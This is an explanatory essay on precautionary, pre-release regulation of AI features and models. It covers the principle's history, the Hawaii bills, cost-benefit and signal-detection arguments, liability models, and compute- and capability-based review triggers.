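# Precautionary regulation of AI features before release, and whether regulators are competent to apply it

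## What precautionary regulation before release means

Precautionary regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means holding back an AI system, or one of its functions, until someone has judged it safe enough, even though nobody has proved that it would do harm. Governments developed this approach for air pollution, pesticides and food, and legislators have recently begun applying it to software.

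Suppose a company is about to give its chatbot a companion persona that remembers the user and talks like a friend. Some psychologists suspect that it will make lonely teenagers lonelier. The company's tests found no such effect, but they lasted only three weeks and the volunteers were adults. Someone must decide whether to delay the launch. If the feature is released and proves seriously harmful, that is a wrongful release. If a regulator stops it and it would have been safe, that is a wrongful hold. Nobody can tell before the launch which mistake is more likely, and most of the argument about precaution concerns what to do in that position.

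### From German environmental law to the European Commission

The principle began in West Germany in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from a word for foresight or making provision. The Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, gives a short official account in *Precautionary principle*. Under the older duty of danger prevention, authorities step in when damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution lets them step in earlier, while the nature, extent, likelihood and even the cause of the damage are still uncertain. They need only plausible or serious indications of a risk, which whoever is causing the concern must then refute.

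Germany's 1974 air pollution law already aimed, among other things, to prevent harmful effects from arising at all, as the extract in the Umweltbundesamt's *Federal Immissions Control Act* shows. The federal government made precaution a guiding principle of its environmental policy in 1976, and again in guidelines of 1986. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Groundwater Protection in Selected Countries*, those guidelines distinguished identifiable risks from risks not yet proven, and called for authorities to act on both.

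International law took up the idea in the 1980s. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which says that if the damage might be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This weak version of the principle requires less than people often remember, because a government may still decline to act if the measure would cost too much. States are also to apply the approach "according to their capabilities", so a country with few laboratories is expected to do less than one with many.

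The strong version came out of a much smaller meeting. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) brought 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists to Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. One of them, Konrad von Moltke, had introduced the German principle to British readers ten years earlier. The participants spoke for themselves, and their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), was not binding on anyone. It covers human health as well as the environment. It leaves out Rio's reference to cost and its condition that the damage be serious or irreversible. It adds that whoever proposes an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, calls this reversal the most controversial part of the principle.

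Under the weak version, the regulator may act on the psychologists' suspicion about the companion persona, but has to make the case for acting. Under the strong version, the regulator need not act, because the company may not launch the persona until it has made the case for doing so. Other formulations lie in between, and there is no universally accepted definition (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2015). *The History of Precaution* (Morag-Levine, 2014) sets out three versions distinguished by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener: uncertainty does not justify inaction; uncertainty justifies action; and uncertainty requires a shift in the burden and standard of proof. The German rule is hard to place among these, because the burden shifts only after the state has produced some evidence.

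In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Commission tried to turn the principle into a procedure. Before invoking it, a decision-maker has to identify a potentially harmful effect and obtain a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, that sets out how uncertain the findings are. Whether to act is then a political decision, separate from the scientific evaluation, about how much risk society will accept. Doing nothing, funding research or warning the public can each be a legitimate response. A total ban is sometimes the only adequate response, though the Commission warned against aiming for zero risk. Any measure has to be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat like cases alike, resemble existing measures in comparable fields, and rest on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting.

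Precautionary measures are also provisional, though they need not have an expiry date. They last as long as the science stays inconclusive and the risk seems too high, and in the meantime someone has to do the research that could end them. Tight budgets and other political priorities do not justify long delays in getting results. A regulator that stopped the companion persona and then merely waited would be breaking these rules. It would have to pay for a study of teenagers or tell the company to run one.

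A particular precautionary measure may place the burden of proof on the producer, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule. European law already required advance approval for medicines, pesticides and food additives, and the legislature had chosen to treat these products as hazardous until the manufacturer showed otherwise. For other products, consumers or public authorities generally have to demonstrate the danger. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, repeats that producers do not bear the burden as a general rule, and notes that authorities may use the principle to stop distribution of a product or order it off the market.

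The Commission was thinking of the environment and of human, animal and plant health. A chatbot that damages teenagers' mental health easily fits that list. An image editor that puts a stranger's face into pornography fits less well, because the harm is mainly to dignity and privacy. To hold back its release, a regulator would have to apply the principle more broadly or use other law.

### The Hawaii bill

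Legislators in Hawaii went further than the Commission and tried to write the strong version into a statute on AI. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have created an office of AI safety and regulation to supervise the development, deployment and use of AI in the state. The bill defined the precautionary principle in three parts: government must take preventive action in the face of uncertainty, those who want to introduce an innovation must show that it does not cause harm, and the state must regulate any activity that might seriously endanger people or their surroundings, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative". The bill required less evidence than German officials, who need plausible indications, or the European Commission, which wants a scientific evaluation first.

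The operative clause is headed "prior written approval required", but its text only requires a company to file "affirmative proof establishing the product's safety" with the office before deploying the product. It includes no step at which the office accepts or rejects the proof. Perhaps the drafters expected the office to add one through its own rules, which it would have had the power to make. The bill also doesn't define an AI product, so read literally, it requires a safety filing for a spelling corrector as well as for a diagnostic tool, although developers of riskier products carry a heavier burden of proof. The bill leaves the maximum fine and the office's budget blank.

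A Senate committee deferred the bill on February 15, 2024, according to LegiScan's *HI SB2572* (2024). Senator Mike Gabbard reintroduced it two years later as *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), with the same definition, heading and blanks. The last action listed in LegiList's *SB 2923* (2026) is the bill's referral to committees on January 30. Hawaii's broader AI governance bills all stalled in committee that session, as Fukumoto (2026) complained in *We Can And Should Do Better Next Session On AI*.

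### Rival defaults and the Collingridge dilemma

Opponents of such bills start from the opposite presumption. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, wants a regime that "treats algorithmic innovations as innocent until proven guilty" and restricts them only on actual evidence of harm. The words appear in Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, an attack on the first Hawaii bill. This is the innovation principle: a new technology may go ahead unless someone shows that it does damage, and product liability and other existing law deal with any damage afterwards. Its supporters hold that people learn what is safe by trying things, and that existing dangers persist where trying things is difficult. The article describes the precautionary principle as a demand for proof that a product will never harm anyone anywhere, which is a fair criticism of one part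 of Hawaii's definition but a poor description of Principle 15.

The philosopher Max More stated the position more fully in what he named the proactionary principle. More considers people's freedom to innovate highly valuable and even critical to humanity. Anyone who proposes to restrict it should therefore assess risks by the available science rather than by popular perception, count the opportunities lost to the restriction along with its direct costs, and keep the measure in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. The European Commission could accept most of this. The disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof while evidence is missing, and More puts it on the person who wants the restriction.

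Both camps face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, of the University of Aston, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time those effects are clear, people and firms depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Supporters of precaution take this as a reason to act early, on limited evidence.

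Supporters of precautionary regulation can point to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which collects case studies of radiation, asbestos, the ozone-destroying chemicals known as CFCs, and eleven other hazards. Radiation injuries were first reported in 1896, and the first credible warnings came in 1898 for asbestos and 1974 for CFCs. With asbestos and CFCs, illness follows exposure by decades, so by the time the effects were undeniable, many thousands of further cancers were already bound to occur. But the agency chose hazards that everyone now accepts are real, so the collection cannot show how many early warnings were false alarms.

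The dilemma is somewhat different for software, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw a feature in an afternoon, which no asbestos manufacturer could do with its product. Withdrawal doesn't help once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, because anyone may have copied them. It also doesn't undo harm to the first users. Collingridge preferred small, reversible steps to prohibition. Staged release, in which a developer opens a model or feature to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in, is close to that approach.

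### What waits, and who can make it wait

A regulator who orders a hold has to say whether it covers a model, a feature, a product or an update. A model is the trained AI system, which people can put to many uses. A feature is a function that a product offers its users by means of a model, such as voice cloning, image editing or a companion persona. A product is everything the customer gets, usually an app with many features and sometimes several models. An update changes any of these after release, and it can change behaviour a great deal even if the name stays the same.

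If a regulator blocks only the persona, the rest of the chatbot still works, whereas blocking the model also stops every product that relies on it, including those that worried nobody. But a reviewer who looks only at features may miss a danger in the model itself, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. That concern is greatest with frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time.

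When regulation applies matters as much as what it applies to. Pre-release review is any outside examination of a model or feature before the public can use it, whether voluntary or compulsory. Approval regulation is the strict form, in which a company may not release the product until a regulator permits it. Under liability and enforcement, courts or agencies act after release if the product injures someone or breaks a rule.

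Hawaii has chosen the later point. On July 14, 2026, the governor signed the Hawaii State Legislature's other *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), now the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act. Operators of conversational AI must tell users they are dealing with a machine, and from January 2028 they must report each year to the state's health department on how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts. According to the Hawaii House Democrats, a breach counts as an unfair or deceptive practice, which the attorney general's department or the Office of Consumer Protection may pursue. The threat of a lawsuit may well make a company more careful before launch, but neither office has to review the companion persona before Monday.

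Three government bodies are most directly involved in examining advanced models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models but has no power to block them. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

### Two senses of competence

When lawyers ask whether regulators are competent to apply precaution, they mean whether the law entitles the regulator to stop a release, while most other people mean whether its staff can tell a dangerous feature from a safe one. Both authority and ability are at issue with AI.

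Morag-Levine's history is about authority. The precautionary principle can be used prescriptively, to demand strict measures against uncertain risks, or permissively, to give the state authority to regulate while the science is unsettled. Disputes between Europe and the United States have mostly been about the permissive use. The EU banned hormone-treated beef although a scientific working group had found no risk to health. When the United States and Canada challenged the ban, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that precaution could not override the duty to carry out a risk assessment. A European court was more lenient in the Pfizer case. It upheld the Commission's decision to withdraw authorisation for an antibiotic in animal feed, against the opinion of a scientific committee that saw no immediate risk to people.

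In both disputes officials went against the experts they had consulted. Courts that deferred to the officials did not decide whether they had judged well, which is a separate question from whether they were entitled to go against the experts. A body can also have the legal power to regulate without the ability to do it well, or the reverse. AISI has people who test frontier models but no power to hold one back. Hawaii's office would have had the power to make rules for every AI product in the state, but its proposed budget was left blank.

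## Deciding whether precaution is justified

A regulator with the authority to stop the companion persona still needs a good reason to do so. Economists and philosophers debated what counts as a good reason long before chatbots existed, and much of their work on wilderness land, food additives and the climate also applies to AI.

### Why waiting for proof can be too late

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should let developers build on wilderness if it will later learn more about what the wilderness was worth. Because developers can build later but cannot restore the wilderness once they have built on it, waiting has what economists call quasi-option value, the value of still having the choice when better information arrives. Gollier and colleagues showed in 2000 that, under certain assumptions about attitudes to risk, more scientific uncertainty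 justifies stricter measures at the start. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, draws on both results and counts the lost option as part of the harm of a wrongful release.

The argument for precaution depends on someone learning something during the delay and on the release being hard to reverse. It is therefore stronger for published model weights than for a persona on the company's own servers, which the company can change or withdraw.

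Whoever does the damage cannot always pay for it, although people who would rather leave matters to the courts assume they will. No payment compensates someone who has died. Even when the harm is purely financial, a company worth $1 billion that causes $50 billion of damage can pay at most a fiftieth of it, because limited liability protects the shareholders' other property. The company's managers know this when they decide how much to spend on safety.

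Software companies can also give a feature to hundreds of millions of people on the same day. A manufacturer of dangerous heaters injures its first customers while much of the stock is still in the warehouse, and can recall the rest. A chatbot feature can reach nearly all its users before the first injuries come to light. Competition makes it harder for a company to hold back voluntarily. Kaivanto cites a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which teams racing to develop a technology skimp on safety because doing so improves their chance of winning.

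### What a hold costs

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known attack on the precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) argues that strong precaution gives regulators no direction, rather than a bad one, because every available step, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. The strong version, he writes in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

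The strong version of the precautionary principle would delay the persona's launch until the company has shown that the persona is safe, but the delay might also do harm. Some lonely teenagers might have found the persona a comfort, and others will turn to a rival app with fewer safeguards. If uncertainty about harm is enough reason to forbid something, the strong version forbids both launching the persona and delaying it.

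Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people still find the principle helpful. People mind losing what they have more than they mind missing a gain of the same size. They tend to see nature as benign and new technology as dangerous. They worry about whatever risks come easily to mind, and about how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. They also look at one problem at a time, so they miss a rule's side effects. A news story about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to self-harm would trigger most of these reactions at once, but newspapers don't report on teenagers who would have been a little less lonely if a chatbot had been available.

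This is a strong argument against the Wingspread statement and the Hawaii bill. It is much weaker against the Rio version, which lets governments take costs into account, and Sunstein accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify a large expense. The existence of risks on both sides also doesn't make them equal, so somebody has to compare them.

Critics in American think tanks stress the benefits people lose while they wait. Castro and McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) argued in 2019 that "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's "concrete benefits". Kaivanto, who quotes the passage, regards their position as a mirror image of the most extreme form of precaution. They also take the benefits for granted, although before a launch the benefits of a companion persona are about as speculative as its harms. Adam Thierer's presumption in favour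 of innovation, as Kaivanto quotes it, is more careful, since a compelling case that a product will do serious harm is enough to stop it. But Thierer also assumes that any other problems can wait until after the launch, and the arguments from irreversibility and limited liability give reason to doubt that.

Rules may also entrench dominant companies. A $2 million review would barely affect a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it may put a start-up that has raised $3 million out of business. Sunstein notes that European farmers invoked precaution against American competitors, who relied far more on genetically modified crops. Legislators could exempt small firms, but small firms can also release dangerous features.

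### Narrower versions of the principle

Philosophers who defend the precautionary principle have mostly narrowed it. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* sets out the dilemma they face. Critics call the weak version true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. They call the strong version incoherent because, as Sunstein argues, precautions also create risks, so the principle forbids the very measures it requires.

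Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, reply that the principle needs to be completed. Most versions that tell people what to do require some kind of action when there is an uncertain threat. Before anyone can use such a rule, a legislator has to specify which hazards count, how much evidence is enough, which measures the rule covers, and whether those measures are compulsory or merely allowed. For the persona, a usable rule might require the regulator to keep the feature from minors for up to three months if at least one sound study suggests serious damage to their mental health.

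Sandin and colleagues would also let regulators ignore very improbable dangers. Their example is an imaginary food colouring with a lifetime cancer risk of one in ten billion billion. To apply a cut-off, a regulator only needs to know whether the probability of harm falls below the chosen level, not the probability itself.

A cut-off excludes far-fetched dangers, but Steel points out that the rule still contradicts itself whenever the precaution's own harm is likely enough to count. If one sound study suggests that the persona damages teenagers and another suggests that lonely teenagers get worse without it, the rule both requires and forbids the hold. Sandin later answered that a precaution always targets a particular danger, so a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is guarding against infection, and resistant bacteria are a separate matter. Steel rightly sees no justification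 for leaving resistance out of the decision. A regulator who ignored side effects in this way would make the mistake Sunstein described.

Stephen Gardiner instead used maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, which Sunstein discusses in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), option A brings you either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B looks wise. Following John Rawls, Gardiner limits maximin to cases in which nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the alternatives might end in disaster. He adds that the disaster must be a realistic possibility.

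Sunstein and Steel both object that these conditions make the decision too easy, because real disputes are about precautions that require large sacrifices. A ban on frontier models would fail the conditions, since it would give up what Sunstein calls extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A month's delay might pass, because it gives up only a month of those gains. But Steel lists a further condition in Gardiner's theory, that the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, and a month's delay prevents nothing unless the reviewers find the flaw. Gardiner's theory would therefore justify few measures, because those reliable enough to meet this condition give up too much.

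*Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls the maximin rule generally a terrible idea for regulatory policy, but attractive under four conditions. Sunstein's 2024 article tells regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst a net loss of $10 million. Maximin recommends a ban, which would be silly. A society that applied the rule to twenty possible catastrophes might also spend everything on the first and have nothing left for ordinary hazards with a 90% chance of happening. But where a catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) takes a middle course by basing precaution on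 risk avoidance, which allows a decision-maker to give the worst outcomes extra weight without ignoring the rest.

Steel's solution is proportionality, the familiar idea that the severity of a measure should match the threat. He defines it by two tests, consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the least costly of the consistent precautions. Steel also rules out versions of the principle that demand so much evidence that scientific uncertainty would prevent the regulator from acting.

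The consistency test can support holding a feature before launch but count against withdrawing it abruptly afterwards. Before Monday nobody depends on the persona, so there is little evidence that a hold would hurt anyone. A year later thousands of teenagers may be attached to it, and a psychiatrist might credibly warn against switching it off overnight. The regulator would then have to look for something gentler, such as closing the feature to new users. That is a good reason to look at such features early. The test is less helpful in deciding what counts as harm. If missing out on a benefit counts, few holds are consistent, but if it doesn't, the regulator considers the risks of release without the benefits that a hold would deny people.

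A more technical objection holds even if nobody can assign probabilities. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, considers a precautionary rule that rejects an option if it is more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe, and accepts both if they are equally likely to. This conflicts with the modest requirement that, other things being equal, an option becomes preferable if a better outcome swaps chances with a worse, likelier one. Suppose two release plans carry the same risk of disaster, but one is more likely to produce something useful. The rule accepts both plans, while the requirement accepts only the better one. A defender could drop the clause about equal risks, but Stewart proves a similar result for a version without it. A regulator who wants to choose coherently must therefore consider more than the chance of catastrophe.

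### Acting on a probability that nobody knows

If other things matter too, the regulator needs some idea of how likely the harm is. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no usable figure exists for the most extreme danger, human extinction caused by AI. They cite a months-long tournament in 2022 in which forecasters tried to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with a proven record in other fields was 0.38%.

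An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable basis for estimating the risk of extinction by AI. A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%, and calculate that a common scoring rule would need about a hundred million forecasts to expose the fault. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting open releases of models, owes them an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk cannot provide one.

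Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that governments have long regulated pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. That is over three times the experts' median in the tournament, and the gap tends to support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about such estimates. Tokson also proposes using precedents such as chess programs, misbehaving chatbots and invasive species to estimate the chances that superhuman AI arrives, that it has the wrong goals and that humanity then dies out, and multiplying the three. But if each could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%.

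Tokson has the better argument about what to do. Unreliable numbers are no reason to do nothing, because the decision to release also rests on a guess about probability. But he goes too far when he recommends maximin for AI without Gardiner's condition that little is lost by following it.

Regulators can sometimes decide without a precise estimate of costs or benefits. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, which means checking whether the decision would change anywhere within the plausible range. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it. If a technology does $500 million of damage and its benefits are at least $600 million, a ban is a bad idea. The method can't settle the decision when the costs fall inside the range of possible benefits. It works better for companion chatbots and image editors than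 for extinction risks, because regulators can look at what happened to users of earlier products.

### Red, amber and green

Kaivanto offers a way to make the comparison exact, and argues that it reconciles the precautionary principle with the innovation principle. The method comes from signal detection theory, which deals with telling a real signal from noise. Suppose that a test gives each product a score, and that harmful products tend to score higher than harmless ones, with some overlap. The regulator picks a cut-off and stops everything above it. A lower cut-off means fewer wrongful releases and more wrongful holds. The best cut-off depends on the ratio of the expected costs of the two errors:

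R = (1 − p) × K(hold) / (p × K(release))

Here p is the probability that the product is harmful, K(hold) is the extra loss from holding back a harmless product, and K(release) is the extra loss from releasing a harmful one. The regulator should set the cut-off at the score that is R times as likely to come from a harmful product as from a harmless one.

If R is very small, the cut-off is so low that practically any score leads to a stop. The product is then in the red zone, where, under the weak precautionary principle, the regulator should step in without waiting for better science. If R is very large, practically no score would justify a stop, and the product is in the green zone of the innovation principle. Between them is the amber zone, where the evidence can still change the decision and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring. A regulator can hold both principles because both follow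 from the same calculation, but only in their weak forms. Someone who refuses to trade a particular harm against anything else has in effect given it infinite weight, which puts the product in the red zone however good it is.

The width of the amber zone depends on how well the test separates harmful products from harmless ones. Kaivanto measures this by d′, the gap between the two average scores divided by their spread. At a d′ of 2, a harmful product outscores a harmless one 92% of the time. With Kaivanto's illustrative margin of tolerance, amber then runs from an R of about 1/1,500 to an R of about 1,500. At a d′ of 0.2, a harmful product outscores a harmless one only 56% of the time, and amber shrinks to the range from 0.57 to 1.75. A regulator with poor tests therefore has to decide almost entirely on prior beliefs about how likely harm is and how bad each kind of error would be. If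 people trust the science so little that d′ is zero for them, amber disappears. As in much of the public argument about AI, those who think wrongful release is the worse error will then want a ban, and those who think the opposite will want no restrictions.

Conventional statistics do not account for R. Many scientists accept a 5% rate of false alarms however harmful each of the two errors would be, so a company that reports "no significant effect" on teenagers has not shown that launching is the better choice. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a way to correct for this mismatch between what scientists report and what officials need.

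The costs in the formula also depend on the measure, so nobody can judge whether precaution is justified for the persona until they specify whether it means a ban, an age limit or a month's delay. Any new risk the measure creates counts against it. For instance, when governments phased out CFCs, manufacturers switched to substitutes, some of which proved toxic in animal tests. If several measures pass, regulators choose among them using ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

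A regulator that chooses to "wait and monitor" must still decide whether the public may use the product in the meantime. Kaivanto proposes a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial that usually lasts about six months. The regulator limits the number of users and the length of the trial, which keeps R from becoming extreme, so the product stays in amber while everyone learns more. This suits a product with a known use but not a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all of the model's uses, and without a list there are no costs to enter in the formula. Kaivanto also concedes that interest groups will fight over every number. The method is therefore weakest for frontier models, though a regulator can still use it to identify which number is in dispute.

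### A worked example with invented figures

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose that a regulator is considering whether to require review of a certain kind of feature before release. Compared with letting everything through, review pays if

p·s·H > (1 − p)(B·d + f·L) + C

The left side is the harm that review prevents. It multiplies the probability p that a feature is seriously harmful, the share s of harmful features that reviewers catch, and the net harm H each would do. The right side is the losses and expense that review brings. Safe features arrive d months late, and each month of delay loses a benefit B. Reviewers wrongly hold a fraction f of the safe features, and each one held loses L. Running the review costs C.

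Let p be 2%, H $3 billion, B $20 million a month, d one month, f 10%, L $100 million and C $2 million. Perfect reviewers would prevent $60 million of expected harm per feature. Review costs 0.98 × ($20 million + $10 million) + $2 million, or $31.4 million. Reviewers therefore have to catch about 52% of harmful features to break even. The answer moves a great deal with p and H:

| Chance of serious harm (p) | H = $1 billion | H = $3 billion | H = $10 billion |
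|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | never pays | never pays | 32% |
| 2% | never pays | 52% | 16% |
| 5% | 61% | 20% | 6% |

In the table, "Never pays" means that review would cost more than it saved even if reviewers caught every harmful feature. A regulator who reviewed every minor update would spend most of their time on such cases.

Precaution can also stop being justified if reviewers are too strict or too slow. In the original example, if reviewers took three months instead of one, no level of skill would make up for the delay. If they wrongly held 25% of safe features, they would have to catch 77% of the harmful ones for review to be worthwhile. Blocking everything would prevent all $60 million of expected harm but cost about $120 million.

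Lowering the cut-off always lets reviewers catch more harmful features, but it also makes them hold more safe ones, so s and f rise together. Kaivanto's formula describes this trade-off, and with these figures R is about 1.6. At a d′ of 1, the best cut-off catches 50% of harmful features and wrongly holds 16% of safe ones, and the regulator loses about $7 million on each feature reviewed. At a d′ of 2, it catches 77%, wrongly holds 11% and gains about $14 million per feature. The regulator breaks even when its evidence is good enough for a harmful feature to outscore a safe one about 82% of the time, and if the regulator is less skilful than that, the public would be better off without the review.

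### Approval, testing and liability

The example treats p as fixed, but companies decide how risky a product to build, and they may decide differently under different rules. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), build a model around that choice. One developer chooses how novel its algorithm will be. More novelty brings more benefit to users, costs more to develop and makes the possible harm to everyone more uncertain. Because the developer has a monopoly, it can charge users the full value of the product. If all N households buy it, the expected payoffs are

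developer: (u − σ²)N² − k

society: (u − (N + 1)σ²)N² − k

where u stands for the benefit, σ² for the expected harm to one person and k for the cost of development. The benefit and the harm per person both grow with the number of users, which is why N is squared. The developer collects all the benefit and suffers only its own share of the harm. With 999 households, it ignores 999 thousandths of the damage, so it builds something too novel.

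Guerreiro and colleagues then add a trial, in which a small group uses the algorithm first and reveals the exact harm. Society should release the algorithm only if the harm per person is at most u/(N + 1). An unregulated developer would release it at any harm up to u, which is a thousand times that limit when there are 999 households. The developer would also skip some trials that society would want.

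Under approval regulation, a regulator who controls both the trial and the release can block every algorithm that does more harm than good. This only partly corrects developers' tendency to choose too much novelty, because even approved algorithms do some harm and developers bear hardly any of it.

If a developer must pay for all the harm its product does to others, its payoff matches society's. It will then choose the right level of novelty, run the right trials and withdraw bad products, so no one needs to approve its decisions. This works only partly under limited liability, where payments cannot exceed revenue. Once a trial has revealed the harm, the developer still makes the right decision, because a sufficiently harmful product earns it nothing. But before the trial it takes too much risk, because it pays no more than its revenue even in the worst outcomes.

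A compulsory trial removes that gamble. Combined with limited liability, it leads the developer to make the socially best choices whenever a trial is worthwhile. The remaining loss comes from delaying products that were safe enough to launch at once, and it is small if the trial is short compared with the product's life. Guerreiro and colleagues see it as an advantage that the developer doesn't need a regulator's approval under this arrangement.

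Their result depends heavily on the assumption that a small trial reveals all the harm. If a feature seriously injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users will miss the injury about nine times in ten. The company would then launch in good faith, and the limit on its liability would matter again. Guerreiro and colleagues expect that measuring such harms will require heavy investment in expertise and computing.

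The model also assumes that courts can trace the harm to the product. That will often be impossible for a teenager's depression, which may have many causes. Without liability, a compulsory trial achieves little, because the developer can see bad results and launch anyway. An approval requirement works better then, because the regulator can refuse products that fail the trial. The case for requiring approval is therefore strongest for features whose victims would struggle to prove in court what harmed them, and the companion persona may well be one.

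## Choosing which features and models must be reviewed

A review can be worth its cost for a companion persona but not for a spelling corrector, and no regulator could examine everything that software companies release in a week. Regulators therefore need a trigger, a criterion for when a company must submit a model, feature or update for review. The best-known triggers depend on the model or the company that trained it, but the harms that worry parents depend more on what a company builds around the model.

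### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and it places extra duties on the developer. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

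Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before they train a model, but they often find out what it can do only after training or even releasing it. A government that relies on compute can therefore ask questions early, though Belfield accepts that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct. Large training runs also need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Few companies can afford such runs, so Belfield expected regulators to deal with only five to ten.

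The number of models above the threshold is growing quickly. By about mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were above 10^25, and 22 more that might be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Experts and EU governments have urged the European Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, but as of April the Commission had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Raising the threshold would keep the workload manageable, but it would also exempt many models from scrutiny even though they would be no safer than before.

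Training compute is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do. A developer can often improve a finished model's answers by letting it do more computation on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none of them imposes any duty based on this later computation. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers can reach frontier capabilities while staying under the threshold, for example by reusing parts of existing models.

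The gap is even wider for consumer features. Epoch AI found no image or audio generators trained with more than 10^25 operations. Stable Diffusion 3, a well-known image generator, used less than a hundredth of that. A regulator who relied on compute alone would review an image editor only if it ran on a very large general model, and might never review a voice cloner.

### Measured capability

The US government now tests AI models directly for dangerous cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, officials maintain a classified benchmark of these capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, consults other officials and decides which models are "covered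 frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

Under this trigger, whether a model qualifies for review depends on how good it is at hacking, whatever its size. The drawback is that someone has to run the benchmark on a model to find out whether it needs review. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director wants access to every model, and this may be the reason. The benchmark also covers only cyber skills. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, expect models to become useful to people designing biological weapons, and a model could be dangerous in that way without being good at hacking. The benchmark would also never select a companion persona for review, however much harm it did.

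Developers cannot check the designation. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), complains of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Keeping the test questions secret helps prevent developers from training their models to pass or fail them, but that is not a reason to keep the whole procedure secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes independent assessments by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August and had still not published it on September 10.

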